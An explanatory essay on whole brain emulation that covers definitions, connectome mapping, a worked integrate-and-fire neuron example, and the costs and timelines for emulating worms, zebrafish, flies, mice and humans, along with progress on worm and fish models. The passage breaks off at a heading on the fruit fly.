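# Emulating small animal brains before the human brain, and whether general intelligence could arise on the way

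## What a brain emulation is, and what it would take to make one

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technique for scanning a particular brain and running a working copy of it on a computer. Nobody has yet made a faithful copy of any animal's brain. Proponents intend to begin with very small brains, such as those of the roundworm *C. elegans* (302 neurons) and the fruit fly (about 140,000), and to move up through the mouse (some 70 million) to the human (86 billion). The worry is that a general intelligence, or even a superhuman one, could appear at one of the animal stages.

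### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford, set out the definitions that the field still uses. Take any system that has a state x(t) at time t. An input I arrives, a rule f turns the old state into the next one, and a second rule g turns the state into an output O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))  and  O(t) = g(x(t))

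For a brain, x might list the voltage of every neuron and the strength of every connection, while O would be the signals that go out to the muscles. A second system, with its own state X and rules F and G, *simulates* the first if the same inputs and nearly the same starting state lead to the same outputs, within some tolerance. It *emulates* the first if, in addition, F is the same rule as f up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. The definition allows relabelling because a computer stores a voltage as a string of bits, but every state of the brain must have exactly one counterpart in the machine, and the counterparts must follow one another as the originals do.

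*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a diary to illustrate the difference. A language model that has learned from someone's diary may write convincingly in the diarist's style. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably generate a plausible answer. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either find the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, so a good match on outputs constrains the inner workings very little.

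The 2008 test is too strict if taken literally. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, and then two copies that start in very slightly different states will drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might well have done.

Sandberg and Bostrom also grade success. A parts list, a complete scan and a database that combines them are groundwork. Level 3, a "functional brain emulation", shows a good range of the basic activity typical of such a brain, such as patterns of sleep and waking. Level 4 has the full behaviour of the species and its full capacity to learn. Level 5 reproduces one individual, with most of its memories and skills, so someone who knows the animal should be able to recognise its emulation. The grades above that are more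 philosophical. They are a copy that can fill a person's social role, one that has the same kind of subjective experience (a "mind emulation"), and one that counts as the same person continuing to exist. Sandberg and Bostrom mostly leave these last grades aside, arguing that nobody knows how to test for them. For the animal stages, the important step is from level 3 to level 4, because level 4 adds learning.

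### Recording, mapping and building

A neuron is a cell that receives and sends electrical signals. Most neurons hold a steady voltage across their outer membrane until incoming signals push it past a threshold, and then the cell fires a brief pulse, or spike. The spike travels to the neuron's synapses, which are its junctions with other cells, and releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter. This raises the next cell's voltage (excitation) or lowers it (inhibition). A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Functional recording measures what the neurons do while the animal is alive. Plasticity refers to the changes in synapses and cells through which a brain learns.

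Zanichelli and colleagues divide emulation into three capabilities, the first of which is recording neural activity. Recordings provide numbers that can't be determined from wiring alone, such as how readily a cell fires, and are later used to check the finished model. Electrodes can detect single spikes, but from a few thousand cells at most. Calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow, has reached about a million cells in a mouse's cortex, though usually at 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to separate the spikes of many neurons. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, estimated that researchers had recorded together about 80% of neurons in the zebrafish larva, 50% in the worm, 2% in the mouse and 1% in the fruit fly.

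Technicians map a brain after death. They preserve it chemically, cut it into sections some tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The cost per neuron has fallen from roughly $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. However, electron microscopy shows very little of the brain's chemistry. It mostly does not show which receptors are at a synapse or which ion channels (the pores that carry current through the membrane) a cell has, and both affect what a signal does when it arrives.

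In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that researchers might infer such properties from the scans, but called this the hardest and least understood part of interpreting them. The problem remains unsolved. In *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, a Chinese news report on fly research, 许 (2026) likewise writes that the complete connectomes that now exist for a few species show how a nervous system is organised but not how it works.

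The third capability is building the model and giving it a body, real or virtual, so that its outputs change what it senses next. In the fly project that 许 describes, researchers connected each of 96 leg muscles in a digital body to the motor neurons that contract it, and connected thousands of bristles and other sensors in the same way. This loop is easy to fake, and after the release of a complete male fly connectome in 2026, people posted videos of "fly brains" playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the source code and concluded that most demonstrations with available code did not show a full loop from sensation to movement.

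### What "running a connectome" means

The arithmetic inside such a model is simpler than one might expect. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons of a fruit fly's brain and gave every one of them the same "leaky integrate-and-fire" rule. The cell adds up its inputs, the total leaks away, and if it reaches the threshold before leaking away, the cell fires. With v for the cell's voltage and s for the drive from its synapses, the rule is:

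dv/dt = (s − (v − V_rest)) / T

ds/dt = −s / τ

s → s + w, whenever a spike arrives through a connection of weight w

The resting voltage V_rest is −52 millivolts (mV) and the threshold is −45 mV. The membrane's time constant T is 20 milliseconds (ms), and the synaptic drive fades with a time constant τ of 5 ms. A spike takes 1.8 ms to affect the next cell. After firing, a cell returns to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 ms. The weight w of a connection is its number of synapses times 0.275 mV, positive if the sending neuron excites and negative if it inhibits.

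Suppose that a neuron is at rest when spikes arrive through 200 excitatory synapses at once. The drive s jumps to 200 × 0.275 = 55 mV. In steps of 1 ms, v moves by one twentieth of the gap between s and its own height above rest, and s loses a fifth of its value. The first step adds 55/20 = 2.75 mV to v. The second adds (44 − 2.75)/20, or about 2.06 mV, and so on:

| Time (ms) | Drive s (mV) | Voltage v (mV) |
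|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0 | −52.00 |
| 1 | 44.0 | −49.25 |
| 2 | 35.2 | −47.19 |
| 3 | 28.2 | −45.67 |
| 4 | 22.5 | −44.58: above threshold, so the cell fires |

The cell then resets, and 1.8 ms later each neuron it connects to receives an input. If only 100 synapses had been active, v would have peaked near −47.7 mV after about 9 ms and fallen back without a spike. With these parameters, it takes about 162 simultaneous synaptic inputs to fire a resting cell.

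Running a connectome means repeating this sum for every neuron at every time step. At the scale of a fly, this takes little computing power. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a hobby project that applies Shiu's parameters to the male fly's 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 ms and runs faster than real time on a single consumer graphics card.

### What the simple model leaves out

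In this scheme all neurons are alike except for their connections, but real neurons differ a good deal. The 1952 Hodgkin–Huxley model tracks the opening and closing of ion channels, so it reproduces the shape of a spike and the way a cell's readiness to fire depends on its recent activity. Multi-compartment models divide the cell into segments with their own voltages, because the branches of a neuron can do some computing before signals reach the cell body. Sandberg and Bostrom cite estimates of about 5 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond for the simplest integrate-and-fire neuron and 1,200 for Hodgkin–Huxley. Using many compartments can multiply the number of operations by a further 1,000 to 10,000.

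The hobby project shows how the simplified version loses accuracy. Cells in the early stages of a fly's visual system signal with smoothly varying voltages and do not spike. Under the integrate-and-fire rule, the signal from the eye got past the first relay but was lost at the second, and the neurons further on fired at 0.9 spikes a second regardless of the camera's input. About 410 cells in the regions for smell and memory began firing 400 times a second and never stopped, because integrate-and-fire neurons do not become less responsive as they keep firing.

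Shiu and colleagues note that their model also omits neuropeptides, slow chemical signals that can change how whole circuits behave, and direct electrical junctions between cells. They add that its neurons are silent until stimulated, so inhibiting a quiet cell has no effect.

For any question about intelligence, a more important omission is change in the strength of synapses. In the equations above, v and s change throughout a run, but w, the synaptic strength, stays fixed, which makes this a fixed-connection model. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that a human emulation of this sort would be a severely confused mind, "trapped in anterograde amnesia", unable to form new lasting memories. It might keep some short-term abilities, since working memory may depend on self-sustaining activity rather than altered synapses, but it could not reach level 4.

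Adding plasticity means adding a rule for how w changes. One well-known candidate strengthens a synapse when the sending cell fires shortly before the receiving cell, and weakens it when the order is reversed. Such a rule is easy to program, but finding out which rule each kind of synapse in a given animal follows is much harder, because a connectome is a snapshot and the changes take hours or days in living tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a count of about 200 chemical species involved in these changes, though they think a handful of variables per synapse would probably cover most of what physiologists observe.

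### Copying without understanding

One can copy a program byte by byte and run it without knowing how it works. Sandberg and Bostrom propose that brains can be copied the same way. Emulating a brain would require a database of its parts and the local rules by which each part affects its neighbours, but not a theory of why a piece of cortex is laid out as it is. The project could in principle succeed without anyone learning how intelligence arises.

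Brain emulation depends on scale separation, which means that below some level of detail, only the bulk effect of finer events matters. Lasers have this property, so their light can be predicted without following individual atoms, but turbulent fluids don't. If brains are like turbulence, emulation is probably infeasible. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most of the experts guessed that the right level lay somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. The question is still open.

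The fly model gives the hypothesis some support. Its equations don't refer to food, and its makers fitted only one number, the 0.275 mV per synapse. When they stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection weights at random, it fired in 1 run out of 100. This suggests that the wiring produced the response, and the makers could reproduce it without first explaining how the wiring works.

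But the local rules have to be right, which takes knowledge that the wiring does not contain. In flies, the neurotransmitter glutamate can excite or inhibit neurons. Shiu and colleagues assumed that it inhibits, and when they tried the opposite assumption, their model no longer suppressed feeding in response to bitter tastes. The builder of the hobby fly replaced its dead visual stages with a standard motion-detection algorithm, which was possible only because biologists already knew roughly what those stages compute. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves accept that emulation needs some understanding of function, if only to decide which data to collect and to test the result. *Connectomics 2.0*, in The Transmitter, reports that neuroscientists still disagree about how much wiring can reveal.

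How worrying the animal stages are depends partly on how far the hypothesis holds. If copying a brain takes little understanding, a laboratory could have a working emulation of a mouse brain without knowing how to make it more intelligent. If copying takes a lot of understanding, the laboratory will have learned principles along the way that others could use to build other kinds of machines.

### General intelligence and superintelligence

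General intelligence here means the ability to learn and solve problems across most of the range of tasks that humans can handle. A superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Both terms describe what a system can do, whereas "emulation" describes how it does it, so a system can be highly capable without being an emulation, and vice versa. Schons classes large language models as simulations with almost no biological realism, although they outperform people at many cognitive tasks. A perfect copy of a roundworm would be a full emulation but would have only a roundworm's cognitive abilities.

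## Which animals would be emulated first, and why

The plan to begin with small animals goes back to the 2008 roadmap, in which Sandberg and Bostrom divided the work into two phases. In the first, researchers would test their methods on small pieces of tissue and settle basic questions, such as how much detail a model needs. The second would begin once researchers had built an automated pipeline that could turn a tissue sample into a working model of that sample with little human help. From then on, Sandberg and Bostrom thought, the main job would be to apply proven methods to larger and larger brains.

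### The milestones of 2008

The roadmap lists these emulations, roughly from the easiest to the hardest:

- Part of a nervous system, such as a retina or a circuit in the visual cortex, modelled from a scan of one brain.
- A eutelic animal, meaning one whose nervous system always has the same set of cells. *C. elegans* is the usual example.
- An invertebrate that can learn, such as a snail or an insect. If researchers train the animal before they scan it, they can check whether the emulation remembers.
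- A small mammal, such as a mouse or a rat, to show that the methods can cope with mammalian anatomy.
- A large mammal, to find out how well memory, skills and individuality survive the copying, and to look into safety.
- A human.

The roadmap also calls for proof that a scan contains enough information. Researchers would scan a nervous system they already understand and check whether they could deduce every relevant property of its cells from the images. If they could not, they would need a different kind of scan, or some way to fill in the missing information, for every animal on the list.

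Sandberg and Bostrom considered the order flexible. They thought researchers might skip the worm, because its neurons are so small that few people had measured their electrical behaviour, and suggested freshwater snails and fruit flies instead. Some of their criteria for a good first animal were practical, such as whether it has a research community, whether work on it could get funding and whether existing computers can handle its brain.

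They also pointed out that the time between stages depends on which technology matures last. If it is computing power, larger animals will follow smaller ones as computers improve. If it is the ability to interpret scans or to model neurons, computers will already be fast enough when that ability arrives, and the field could move from simple to complex brains quite suddenly.

### The case for insects

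In *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, Collins (2018) proposed insects as an intermediate goal on the way to the human brain, partly because emulating a human brain sounds too radical to fund. Collins argued that a convincing virtual insect would show that the method works, and that governments and companies might then pay for emulations of mammal brains.

Insects also have more interesting abilities than their size suggests. Fruit flies combine information from several senses and make decisions that go beyond fixed instinct. Honeybees can count small numbers, remember things for months, and tell one another where food is by dancing. Collins hoped engineers could copy the circuits behind such abilities for robots and AI, perhaps without fully understanding them, although this would be harder if the parts of an insect's brain turn out to be closely entangled.

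The virtual insect Collins had in mind is much more detailed than the fly model described earlier. Its neurons would have many compartments and its synapses would change with experience. It would also include chemical signalling, the influence of glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), and rougher models of the muscles, senses and hormones. Collins expected the hormones to be among the hardest parts, because their effects depend so much on context. Collins estimated that the largest supercomputers could already handle the computing, and that the whole project was feasible within 20 years, by about 2038.

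Researchers have since completed connectomes of a female fly's brain and a male fly's entire central nervous system. Collins noted that the first electron-microscope images of a whole fly brain took about seven minutes for each of 7,050 slices, or 34 days without a break. A bee's brain has roughly 25 times the volume, so the same microscope would need more than two years to image it.

### The 2025 plan

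Zanichelli and colleagues also put small animals first, but for a more specific reason. No foreseeable technology can record all the neurons of a living mouse at a useful speed, because brain tissue scatters light and microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 mm. Mapping a dead brain has no such limit, since technicians can take as long as they like. Researchers may one day have a complete wiring map of a mouse or human brain, but they won't have complete recordings of its activity, so they will have to work out what the neurons do from their structure and chemistry.

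The plan is to learn how to do that in animals small enough to measure everything. Researchers would map the wiring, label molecules and record activity in the same individual worms, zebrafish larvae and fruit flies. They would then build emulations and leave out some details to find out which ones matter. They would also look for rules that predict a cell's behaviour from its structure. Meanwhile, other groups would make it cheaper to map mammalian brains and run large models. Zanichelli and colleagues add that working emulations of small animals would help to justify spending far more on a mouse.

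People in the field disagree about which animal should go first. In 2023 a group that included Gal Haspel and Edward Boyden proposed working out how each of the worm's neurons responds to its inputs by systematically disturbing the cells and watching the effects. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the group expected to need thousands of hours of experiments but had not published a detailed budget. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, argues in the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that the field must first master brains of under a million neurons, "most likely in zebrafish".

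The fish larva's great advantage is its transparency. It also breathes through its skin until it is about 15 days old, so researchers can hold it still in a gel and watch its brain without anaesthetic. It is a vertebrate, and its neurons fire spikes as ours do. But pigment usually obscures the brain after a week or two, and the brain grows so quickly that larvae a few hours apart in age can differ substantially. Researchers make most recordings when the fish is five or six days old and doesn't remember much.

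An adult fly is more stable and has a richer range of behavior, including courtship, fighting and flight. Geneticists can switch particular types of neuron on or off more precisely in the fly than in any other animal. But its brain is hard to see into because it is full of air-filled breathing tubes that scatter light, so the best recordings currently come from the fish, although the fly has the best wiring data.

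### Sizes, costs and dates

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Brain volume (mm³) | Wiring map in September 2025 | Estimated cost and date of an emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | about 7,000, plus 600 electrical junctions | 0.002 to 0.006 (whole body) | about ten worms mapped | $10 million or more; no date |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | no total available | 0.08 | whole brains imaged, corrections under way | $100 million or more; 2029 to 2034 |
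| Fruit fly | 140,000 | over 50 million | 0.04 | complete for both sexes | $100 million or more; 2029 to 2034 |
| Honeybee | about 1 million | about 1 billion | about 1 | none | low hundreds of millions; "within the decade" |
| Mouse | 70 million | about 230 billion | 420 to 460 | 1 mm³ of cortex, partly corrected | $1 billion; 2030s |
| Macaque | about 6 billion | no total available | about 100,000 | small samples of cortex | no estimate |
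| Human | 86 billion | 100 to 1,000 trillion | 1.0 to 1.4 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, 104 neurons corrected | tens of billions; late 2040s |

Most of the sizes come from Zanichelli and colleagues, but a few of the entries are rough estimates. The bee's synapse count is based on Collins's assumption of 1,000 synapses per neuron. The mouse's count is based on applying the synapse density of the cubic millimetre of visual cortex in which software found 523 million synapses to the whole brain. The macaque's brain volume is calculated from the 208 exabytes that images of the brain would fill.

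The cost and date estimates are even less certain. Schons gives three to eight years for a well-validated emulation at the scale of a fly, and calls this a guess informed by trends and dozens of conversations with experts. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the larger report, puts the cost of such a project in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and includes bees among the candidates. For the worm, it gives only a budget category for an end-to-end project.

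Schons makes the mouse estimate conditional on success with a smaller brain, and allows that it could cost ten times as much and take ten years longer. For the human brain, Schons allows 20 to 50 more years, so the range runs from the late 2040s to nearly the end of the century. The human budget also looks optimistic. Elsewhere in the essay, Schons extrapolates that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, more than the tens of billions given for the entire emulation. Both figures can be right only if prices keep falling.

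The largest gap in the plan is between insects and mammals. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly but 10,000 times the brain volume, because its neurons are much larger and have longer branches. The 2008 roadmap included a large mammal between the mouse and the human, but the 2025 cost estimates skip that step, so there is no estimate for the macaque.

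### What it would take to map a mouse

The size of mammalian neurons matters most for proofreading, the correction of the software's tracing by hand. For the fly brain, Zanichelli and colleagues give an average of 19 minutes per neuron. For a sample of human cortex, experts needed more than 3.5 hours per neuron. Schons puts a mouse neuron at 40 hours or more. Multiplying each rate by the mouse's 70 million neurons, and counting 2,000 working hours to the year, gives very different totals:

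| Rate taken from | Hours per neuron | Total hours | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain | 0.32 | 22 million | 11,000 |
| Human cortex | 3.5 | 245 million | 122,500 |
| Schons's figure for the mouse | 40 | 2.8 billion | 1.4 million |

In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated the cost of a mouse connectome. According to Schons, the imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the project could take up to 17 years.

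That proofreading budget works out at $100 to $300 per neuron. At 3.5 hours per neuron, it would pay proofreaders $29 to $86 an hour, a believable rate for skilled work. At 40 hours, it would pay $2.50 to $7.50 an hour. So the Wellcome figure fits the human cortex rate fairly well, but it would be much too low if Schons's 40 hours were typical of the whole brain.

The figure of 3.5 hours per neuron probably isn't typical of the whole mouse brain. About 52 million of the mouse's 70 million neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and most of those are tiny cells with few branches. If the cerebellar neurons took no longer than fly neurons and the rest took 3.5 hours each, the total would still be about 80 million hours, or some 40,000 person-years.

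Better software changes the proofreading estimate more than any of these adjustments. Schons credits PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing tool from Google Research, with reducing human proofreading about 80-fold. Trained on thousands of corrected neurons, it rejects joins between fragments that would produce an implausible shape. An 80-fold reduction would cut 245 million hours to about 3 million, which would cost between $90 million and $260 million at the hourly rates above. Imaging would then cost as much as proofreading.

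Schons now thinks a mouse connectome could be completed in about five years for $100 million. That is less than Wellcome's estimate for the imaging alone, so it also depends on replacing electron microscopes. The proposed replacement is expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue with a polymer until the synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, combines it with protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a demonstration on about 10 million cubic micrometres of mouse brain, in which the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. A whole mouse brain is some 44,000 times larger than that sample. The $100 million figure is a reasonable target, but nobody has yet shown that the method works at close to the scale required.

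### The argument for starting small

Much of the case for starting with small animals is that researchers can pay to fail and try again. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of a worm fill 4 to 12 terabytes and those of a fly brain about 80. A mouse brain would fill about a million terabytes, and a human brain at least 2,000 times that. The team that recorded a zebrafish larva's brain activity and then scanned the same brain needed hundreds of attempts, according to Schons, and the work has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Hundreds of attempts at a mouse brain would cost more than anyone could pay.

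Low costs in small animals don't automatically carry over to larger ones, though, so a cheap fly connectome is little evidence that a mouse connectome would be affordable. Recent fish work cost about $100 per neuron, while Schons gives $1,000 per neuron in rodents for proofreading alone. The total would have to fall to about $10 per neuron for a mouse connectome to cost $1 billion.

#### Recording every neuron

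A small brain is also the only kind in which researchers might check a model against every neuron at once. They have not yet done this for even 90% of the neurons in any animal. Smaller brains are not always easier to record. Researchers have recorded a larger share of the neurons in a fish larva than in a worm that has only a few hundred. A crawling worm is hard to track because it swings its head by nearly twice the head's width every second and bends its body into loops. Schons says that no current algorithm can follow it through all these shapes.

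Recording speed is a further problem. The best recordings of nearly the whole fish brain capture about one frame a second, roughly a hundred times too slow for the fastest neurons. A newer method that tracks voltage directly recorded 25,000 to 33,000 neurons in one fish, about a quarter to a third of the brain, at 200 frames a second. Complete recording therefore looks achievable in the fish, but the physics of light limits it in the mouse.

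Worms raise another difficulty, because most of their neurons are thought not to fire spikes. These neurons signal with smoothly varying voltages and rely heavily on chemicals that drift between cells instead of crossing a synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues accept that this makes it hard to apply lessons from the worm to other animals. For instance, researchers could do little to test a method for fitting spiking neurons to data on a worm. This is a good reason to prefer the fish or the fly, whose brains mostly use spikes, but it does not count against small animals in general.

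#### Many animals that are nearly the same

Laboratory worms are nearly copies of one another. Researchers can identify the same neuron in each animal, so they can record some cells in one worm and others in another, then combine the results. This helps because models need so much data. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a project in which neural networks trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict the worms' brain activity about 20 time steps ahead. Reaching 180 steps by the same method would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. That is a lot of work, but worms are cheap and breed quickly.

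However, even worms of the same sex and age can differ in up to 40 or 50% of their synaptic connections. A model that combines many animals may therefore describe an average that matches no real worm. The original connectome had this problem too, since its makers pieced it together from several worms, including a larva and a male.

Worms differ too little from one another to make a demanding test of level 5, the copy of one particular animal. Flies are better because even genetically identical flies have stable individual habits, such as a preference for turning left, that last for days. A good emulation of one fly should share that fly's habits.

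#### Rules that carry over to larger brains

The 2025 plan depends above all on finding rules that link structure to function. For example, a rule might give the voltage change that a synapse of a certain size, with certain receptors, causes in the next cell. Researchers would find the rules in animals where they can measure both structure and activity, and test them on animals they hadn't used to find the rules. They would then apply the rules to a mouse brain, for which they would have only the map and the chemistry.

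One way to collect the data is to activate neurons one by one and measure how the others respond. A fly's 140,000 neurons form nearly 20 billion ordered pairs, which is far too many to test. But only about 0.01% of pairs are in direct contact, so a wiring map could narrow the search to about 2 million pairs. Zanichelli and colleagues note that this proposal works only if neurons without a direct connection have little direct effect on each other.

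Research on the worm gives some reason to doubt that a connectome would be enough for emulation. Researchers measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head and compared the results with the wiring. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because chemicals were carrying them outside the synapses. Rules based on wiring alone would therefore have failed. Small animals are useful for finding such problems.

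It is harder to say whether the rules will transfer, because small brains are not scaled-down versions of large ones. Insects have no cortex, and even mammals differ greatly from one another. In a comparison of cortex samples, macaque neurons received two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than mouse neurons. Mice also rely little on vision and see so poorly that they would count as legally blind. Evolution has kept many of the same molecules across species, so a rule about how one kind of receptor works might well transfer, but a rule about how a whole brain region behaves probably would not.

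Researchers could instead look for the rules in a small block of mammalian brain, which avoids the jump between species. The MICrONS project, an American consortium, recorded about 75,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex and then mapped the same block. However, a block of cortex has lost most of its inputs and controls no body, so it is hard to tell whether a model of it behaves correctly. With a whole fly, researchers can at least check whether the model walks. Sandberg and Bostrom gave a similar warning about emulating parts of a brain whose inputs and outputs are poorly understood. The two approaches work best together, and small animals are less essential for finding the rules than the plan can suggest.

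#### Only one chance with a human brain

Scanning destroys the brain, so nobody can try again with the same person if technicians preserve the brain badly or the scan misses a molecule that turns out to matter for memory. But researchers can train a fly to avoid an odour, scan its brain and see whether the emulation avoids the odour too. If it doesn't, they can change the method and try another fly.

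This argument is strongest for people who hope to survive as emulations. It matters less if the first human emulation is not meant to reproduce a particular person. Schons expects this to be the case, because researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many brains. Losing one donated brain would then be a setback rather than a disaster. But combining data would also delay finding out whether memories survive scanning, which the animal stages were supposed to show.

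#### The worm's long history

Critics often point out that scientists have had a wiring map of the worm since 1986 but still have no emulation of it that the field accepts. People were planning comprehensive models in the 1990s. OpenWorm, a volunteer project begun in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that can crawl but has yet to reproduce the full range of worm behaviour. If no one has managed to emulate 302 neurons in forty years, the critics say, a plan that goes on to 70 million is not serious.

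Zanichelli and colleagues reply that the early projects had the wiring but lacked data on how the neurons behave. Researchers could not control worm neurons with light until 2005, and recordings from large numbers of them came later. The work was also scattered among laboratories that each had only some of the necessary skills, and no institution took responsibility for the whole animal.

The history fits this explanation, since computing power was never the obstacle and the electrical properties of most worm neurons remain unmeasured. But if the explanation is right, the number of neurons is a poor guide to how hard an animal is to emulate, which weakens the case for starting with the smallest brain. A well-funded project could test the explanation by collecting the missing data for a worm, fish or fly. If it still could not build a faithful model, lack of data would no longer be enough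 to explain the failure, and the prospects for emulating a mouse would look much worse.

### How to treat an emulated animal

Experiments on emulated animals raise the question of whether the emulations can suffer. Collins thinks that an accurate insect emulation may well have some form of consciousness, and sees it as a chance to work out ethical rules before anyone emulates a person. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that virtual animals could replace live ones in laboratories, but added that concern for animal welfare might come to cover the virtual ones too. In a 2014 paper, *Ethics of Brain Emulations*, Sandberg argued that since we can't tell whether an emulation feels anything, we should assume that it may have the same mental properties as the original animal and treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse would get the same protection as a live laboratory mouse. Protecting an emulation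 that feels nothing would waste some effort, but that is less serious than hurting one that feels pain, perhaps in thousands of copies. Existing rules on animal research would carry over fairly easily, and experimenters would gain the option of blocking the activity that underlies pain without the side effects of a drug.

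## What models of worm, fish, fly and mouse brains can do so far

Nobody has yet built an emulation that learns as its animal does, which is level 4 on the 2008 scale. Existing models are partial, and most cover one circuit or a few behaviours. A wiring map doesn't supply every value a model needs, so modellers guess the missing ones, fit them to recordings, or train the model on a task until it works. How much a model's success proves depends a good deal on which method they used.

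### The worm

John White and colleagues spent 15 years on the worm's wiring diagram, published in 1986. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and could not handle the job, so they traced neurons on printed micrographs with coloured pens. White's team found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The diagram showed which cells connect but not how strongly. In 2019 another team remapped the worm and estimated the strength of each synapse from the number of tissue sections it spans.

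The OpenWorm volunteers tried to simulate a moving worm from this wiring. Their 2018 overview, *OpenWorm*, describes two linked programs, one for the neurons (c302) and one for a body moving through fluid or gel (Sibernetic). Physiologists had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the volunteers used values from related channels in other species. The simulated worm could crawl, but signals travelled only from the neurons to the body, so nothing it encountered could affect its neurons.

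Lei Ma's group at Peking University closed that loop with BAAIWorm, published in December 2024. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes it as a combined model of brain, body and environment. A chemical that attracts the worm stimulates the model's sensory neurons, and the neural network controls 96 muscles. The muscles bend a body made of 3,341 small tetrahedra, and the movement changes how much of the chemical the worm senses. The body simulation runs in real time at 30 frames a second.

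The brain part of the model covers 136 of the worm's 302 neurons. It divides each neuron into many compartments, all shorter than 2 micrometres, and includes 14 types of ion channel. The group checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings from real cells and assigned parameters to the others by functional group. They used a program to search for synapse properties that reproduced the activity seen in calcium imaging, without strictly requiring those properties to match the known neurotransmitters.

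Zanichelli and colleagues report that after this fitting, the correlations between neurons had a mean squared error of 0.076 against the recordings. Its square root, about 0.28, is a sizeable error on a scale from −1 to 1. The error is also more a measure of fit than a test of the model, because the program chose the synapses to match recordings of this kind.

The model's behaviour is better evidence. The simulated worm zigzags realistically towards the attractant. When the group removed the synapses and gap junctions, or the neurons' branches, the pattern of activity broke down and the worm had trouble moving forward. So the movement depends on the network as well as the simulated body. But the model has only this one behaviour, and more than half of the neurons are missing.

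### The zebrafish larva

Fish modellers have had plenty of recordings of brain activity but very little data on how the neurons connect. A team published electron-microscope images of a whole larval brain in 2022, and software has since traced the cells and located the synapses. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected that correcting the tracing by hand would take a few more years.

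A newer project, ZAPBench, may be more useful because it would give modellers both the wiring and the activity of nearly a whole vertebrate brain from one individual. Researchers recorded over 70,000 neurons in one larva for about two hours while it responded to nine kinds of visual scene, then imaged the same brain to map its wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues expected the map in about a year.

#### Holding the eyes still

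Modellers have also worked on single circuits, including one that keeps the eyes in place. To look somewhere new, the brain sends a brief signal that moves the eyes, and it then needs a steady signal to hold them there. Mathematically, it has to integrate velocity to get position.

A group of neurons can do this by exciting itself. Suppose that its activity r would normally die away with a time constant T, and that it feeds a fraction k of the activity back to itself:

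dr/dt = (−r + kr) / T

The activity then fades with a time constant of T/(1 − k). If T is 0.1 seconds, a k of 0.9 gives the group a memory of 1 second, and a k of 0.99 gives it 10 seconds. A small error in connection strength therefore greatly changes the behaviour.

In 2024 Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in a piece of brainstem that contains this circuit. They built a linear model, in which each neuron's firing rate depends on a weighted sum of its inputs. They set each weight to the fraction of the receiving neuron's synapses that came from the sending neuron, and used earlier work on neurotransmitters to help decide which connections excite and which inhibit.

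They compared how strongly each population of neurons responds to eye position in the model and in older recordings from 20 larvae. The model's distribution of response strengths matched the recordings for each population, although its wiring came from a single fish. This is good evidence that wiring can predict activity, at least in a small circuit whose job biologists already understood.

#### A swimming robot and a forecasting network

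simZFish, which Liu and colleagues published in 2024, uses no wiring map. It reproduces the optomotor response, in which a fish swims to keep its place when the whole scene drifts past. The group began with recordings of 3,070 neurons in 12 fish and the behaviour of 38 fish. They sorted the neurons into types and represented the average firing of each population by a single unit. The simulated body has seven segments and two cameras for eyes.

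The group also built a robot with the same controller, and it held its position in moving water using only vision. This strongly supports their account of the circuit, but it isn't evidence that one can copy a brain without understanding it, because the group worked out what the neurons do before they built anything.

Other researchers have trained a neural network on the ZAPBench recordings to predict the next frames of brain activity from earlier ones. They trained it on 1.4 hours of data from eight of the nine visual conditions, then tested it on unseen stretches of those eight and on the ninth condition. In the ninth, its predictions were better one step ahead than further ahead. Training it first on two other fish did not help.

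The forecasting network has no body and does not model how the scene affects the brain or how the brain moves the tail. By the 2008 definitions, it is a simulation of brain activity, however accurate its forecasts become. The networks trained on recordings from 284 worms are also simulations.

### The fruit fly

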